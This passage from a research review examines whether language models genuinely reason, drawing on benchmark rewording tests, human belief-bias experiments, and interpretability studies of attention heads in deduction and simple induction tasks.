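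Hua and colleagues also trained models on each version. Models trained on letters improved on letters but did much worse on words, especially at the harder levels, while models trained on words did well on both. This fits the limited transfer from ArgGYM's symbols to tests in English. All of ContextHub's models date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

Replacing the familiar symbols in A2RBench's puzzles lowered GPT-5's score sharply but hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Any argument that falling scores show pattern matching therefore has to be made separately for each model.

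### People react to content too

If reasoning had to depend only on logical form, people would not count as reasoning either. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 99 people read statements that ranked nine animals by weight and had to say which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. The ranking matched reality for about half of the people and was shuffled for the rest, so a dog might outweigh a horse. People given the shuffled ranking were less accurate, particularly when the right answer contradicted what they knew about the animals.

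These people could evidently reason, but their knowledge sometimes interfered. The same may be true of a model. A model that judged arguments only by whether their conclusions were true in the real world would reject every valid argument with a false conclusion. If a model accepts most of these arguments, it is using more than real-world truth to judge them, even if it accepts fewer than it should.

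Russin and colleagues gave language models similar problems, such as ordering US states by population. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject, models that had to answer immediately were more accurate with true statements than with reversed ones. When they could write out their reasoning first, accuracy on the reversed statements rose in 98 of the 110. The interference is therefore common, but written reasoning usually reduces it.

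Format failures can also look like reasoning failures. In DeFAb's June results, changing the wording mainly changed how many answers the program could read. Sometimes both kinds of failure occur together. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3.5-2B gave no answer in the required place on 71% of ArgGYM's problems, and it solved only 3.6% of the rest.

### Two meanings of "reasoning"

The two sides partly disagree about what "reasoning" means. In the behavioural sense, a model reasons if its answers stay correct when a problem is reworded without changing its logic, and change appropriately when the logic changes. In the process sense, a model reasons if its internal computation carries out the inference, for example by finding the relevant rule, checking its condition and drawing the conclusion.

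Success on a test doesn't prove that a model reasoned, because an enormous table of stored answers could pass any finite test of behaviour without making an inference. Failure doesn't rule out reasoning either, since someone could apply every rule correctly to a misread premise and give the wrong answer. Tests that use renaming, rewording or held-out cases give direct evidence about behaviour, but they provide evidence about the process only by making some explanations of that behaviour less likely.

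Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, built small networks in which reasoning and pattern matching can be distinguished. The networks saw an example and had to complete "cup hat" by the same pattern. If the example was "sun pen pen" (pattern ABB), the answer was "hat". If it was "sun pen sun" (pattern ABA), the answer was "cup".

In some training sets, half of the words appeared only in the A position and the other half only in the B position, so networks could learn which words belonged where without learning the pattern. The networks scored close to 100% on ordinary new problems, but when Li and Webb swapped the positions of the words, those with a small vocabulary failed. Those with a larger vocabulary still succeeded, so biased training data did not always lead to a shortcut.

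Li and Webb then looked for an internal representation of the pattern. They replaced the network's internal signal for "this word is an A" with the one for "this word is a B", and counted how often the answer switched to the one the opposite pattern would give. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the answer switched 5% of the time in networks that had learned two patterns and 95% of the time in networks that had learned ten. Both kinds of network had reached 95% accuracy when Li and Webb measured this, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them.

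With much more training, the networks that had learned only two patterns also developed the representation, so their process changed after the score had stopped improving. But a low switching rate does not prove that a network has no general method, because the experiment tests for only one.

### Evidence from inside larger models

Researchers have found similar mechanisms in full-sized language models. They mostly study *attention heads*, components that move information from one part of the text to another. They usually copy a head's activity from one problem into another, or switch the head off, and see how the answer changes.

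Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the ABA and ABB patterns in Llama3-70B, which completed 95% of them correctly after two examples. They found that attention heads in the early layers mark each word by its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers then predict which role comes next, and heads in the later layers look up the word with that role in the current problem. Because the words were random, the model could not have relied on associations between them. This is the closest evidence here to the induction tests, but choosing between two patterns is far simpler than finding a rule about trains.

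In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) identified attention heads that select which fact and which rule to use next in a deduction. These make up about 3% of the models' heads. Switching them off greatly lowered scores on two deduction tests, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, but only slightly lowered scores on MMLU's general-knowledge questions. The prompts included worked examples in a fixed symbolic format, so some of these heads may be needed to follow that format rather than for deduction in general.

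Chen and colleagues gave four open models facts, a formula and a question, and had them answer without writing out any steps. The models used the facts mainly in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the question in late ones. This order stayed the same when the formula came before the facts, so it did not simply follow the layout of the prompt.

The analysis covers only cases where a model answered both a problem and a slightly altered version correctly. Mistral-7B did this in 35% of the pairs with the facts first. The alteration reversed the right answer, so a model guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time. Some of the apparent successes may therefore be lucky guesses, though this is a smaller concern for Qwen3-8B, which got both right in 75% of pairs.

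Other researchers have found that knowledge and logic are mixed inside models. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, had ten models judge whether arguments were valid. An argument such as "all canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" counts as valid, although its conclusion is false. When Qwen3-14B answered without writing out its reasoning, it recognised 97% of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones. When it wrote out its reasoning, the figures were 95% and 93%.

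In the two models studied most closely, the patterns of activity for "valid" and "true" were similar, and adding the pattern for "true" could make a model call an invalid argument valid. The patterns remained similar when the models wrote out their reasoning, even though the bias in their answers had nearly disappeared. A model can therefore behave stably without cleanly separating logic from knowledge internally. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites earlier research with a similar finding, that models learn reasoning mechanisms that are independent of content but entangled with knowledge of the world.

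Russin and colleagues found a clearer separation between recall and reasoning from the prompt in Qwen3-32B. When they erased the internal information that ranks US states by population, the model became worse at comparing states from memory but could still reason from statements in the prompt. When they switched off 32 attention heads that process those statements, the model became worse at reasoning from the prompt but could still compare states from memory. This finding is compatible with the earlier result on validity, because judging an argument's validity and ordering states may use different parts of a model.

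All these studies concern deduction or very simple induction. They support the view that some models apply stated rules by general internal steps, which abduction and defeasible inference also require. They do not show how a model selects between rival explanations or identifies an exception that blocks a default. The studies also tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and outside researchers cannot run the same experiments on the highest-scoring proprietary models without access from the companies that own them.

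### Both sides' best evidence from current models

Those who think success shows reasoning can point to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model in ArgGYM. At high effort, it solved 119 of 120 problems that required overturning a justified claim. These problems use random names, and the verifier recomputes the status of the claims after the model's changes, so recalling facts or giving a plausible-looking answer would not be enough. The model's success rate across all tasks fell only moderately as the theories became more complex, from 88.1% on the five simplest levels to 76.5% on the five most complex.

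Sceptics can point to three analysis tasks where the same model's results depend heavily on the method the prompt gives for comparing arguments. The table shows the percentage of problems solved under the last-link and weakest-link principles, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for comparison.

| Task | Gemini, last-link | Gemini, weakest-link | DeepSeek, last-link | DeepSeek, weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
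| Explain why support for a claim fails | 100.0 | 15.0 | 28.3 | 73.3 |
| Give the status of several claims | 96.7 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 21.7 |
| Predict the effect of an update | 95.0 | 78.3 | 53.3 | 40.0 |

This accounts for Gemini's plateau of 57.5% on explaining why support fails. At every level of effort, it solved nearly all the last-link problems and fewer than a fifth of the weakest-link ones. DeepSeek's score of 73.3% shows that most of the weakest-link problems are solvable. Gemini can also use the weakest-link principle, since it usually predicts the effect of an update correctly.

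The errors could mean that the model does not understand the principle, since a model that did would apply it whatever the question. But such regular errors could also come from consistently misreading one instruction, and a model that does this may still reason well from its misreading. The tasks also use different theories, some of which may depend on a detail of the principle that others do not test. Asking different questions about the same theory would help to settle this.

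Deveci and colleagues also repeated their more controlled comparison on the trained Qwen3.5-4B, switching the principle but keeping the theories and questions the same. Switching from last-link to weakest-link lowered the score by 25 points, from 55.0% to 30.0%, compared with 3 points before training. Switching in the other direction raised the trained model's score from 23.3% to 41.7%. Training improved the model's answers much more under last-link than under weakest-link, which is hard to describe as a general improvement in reasoning about exceptions.
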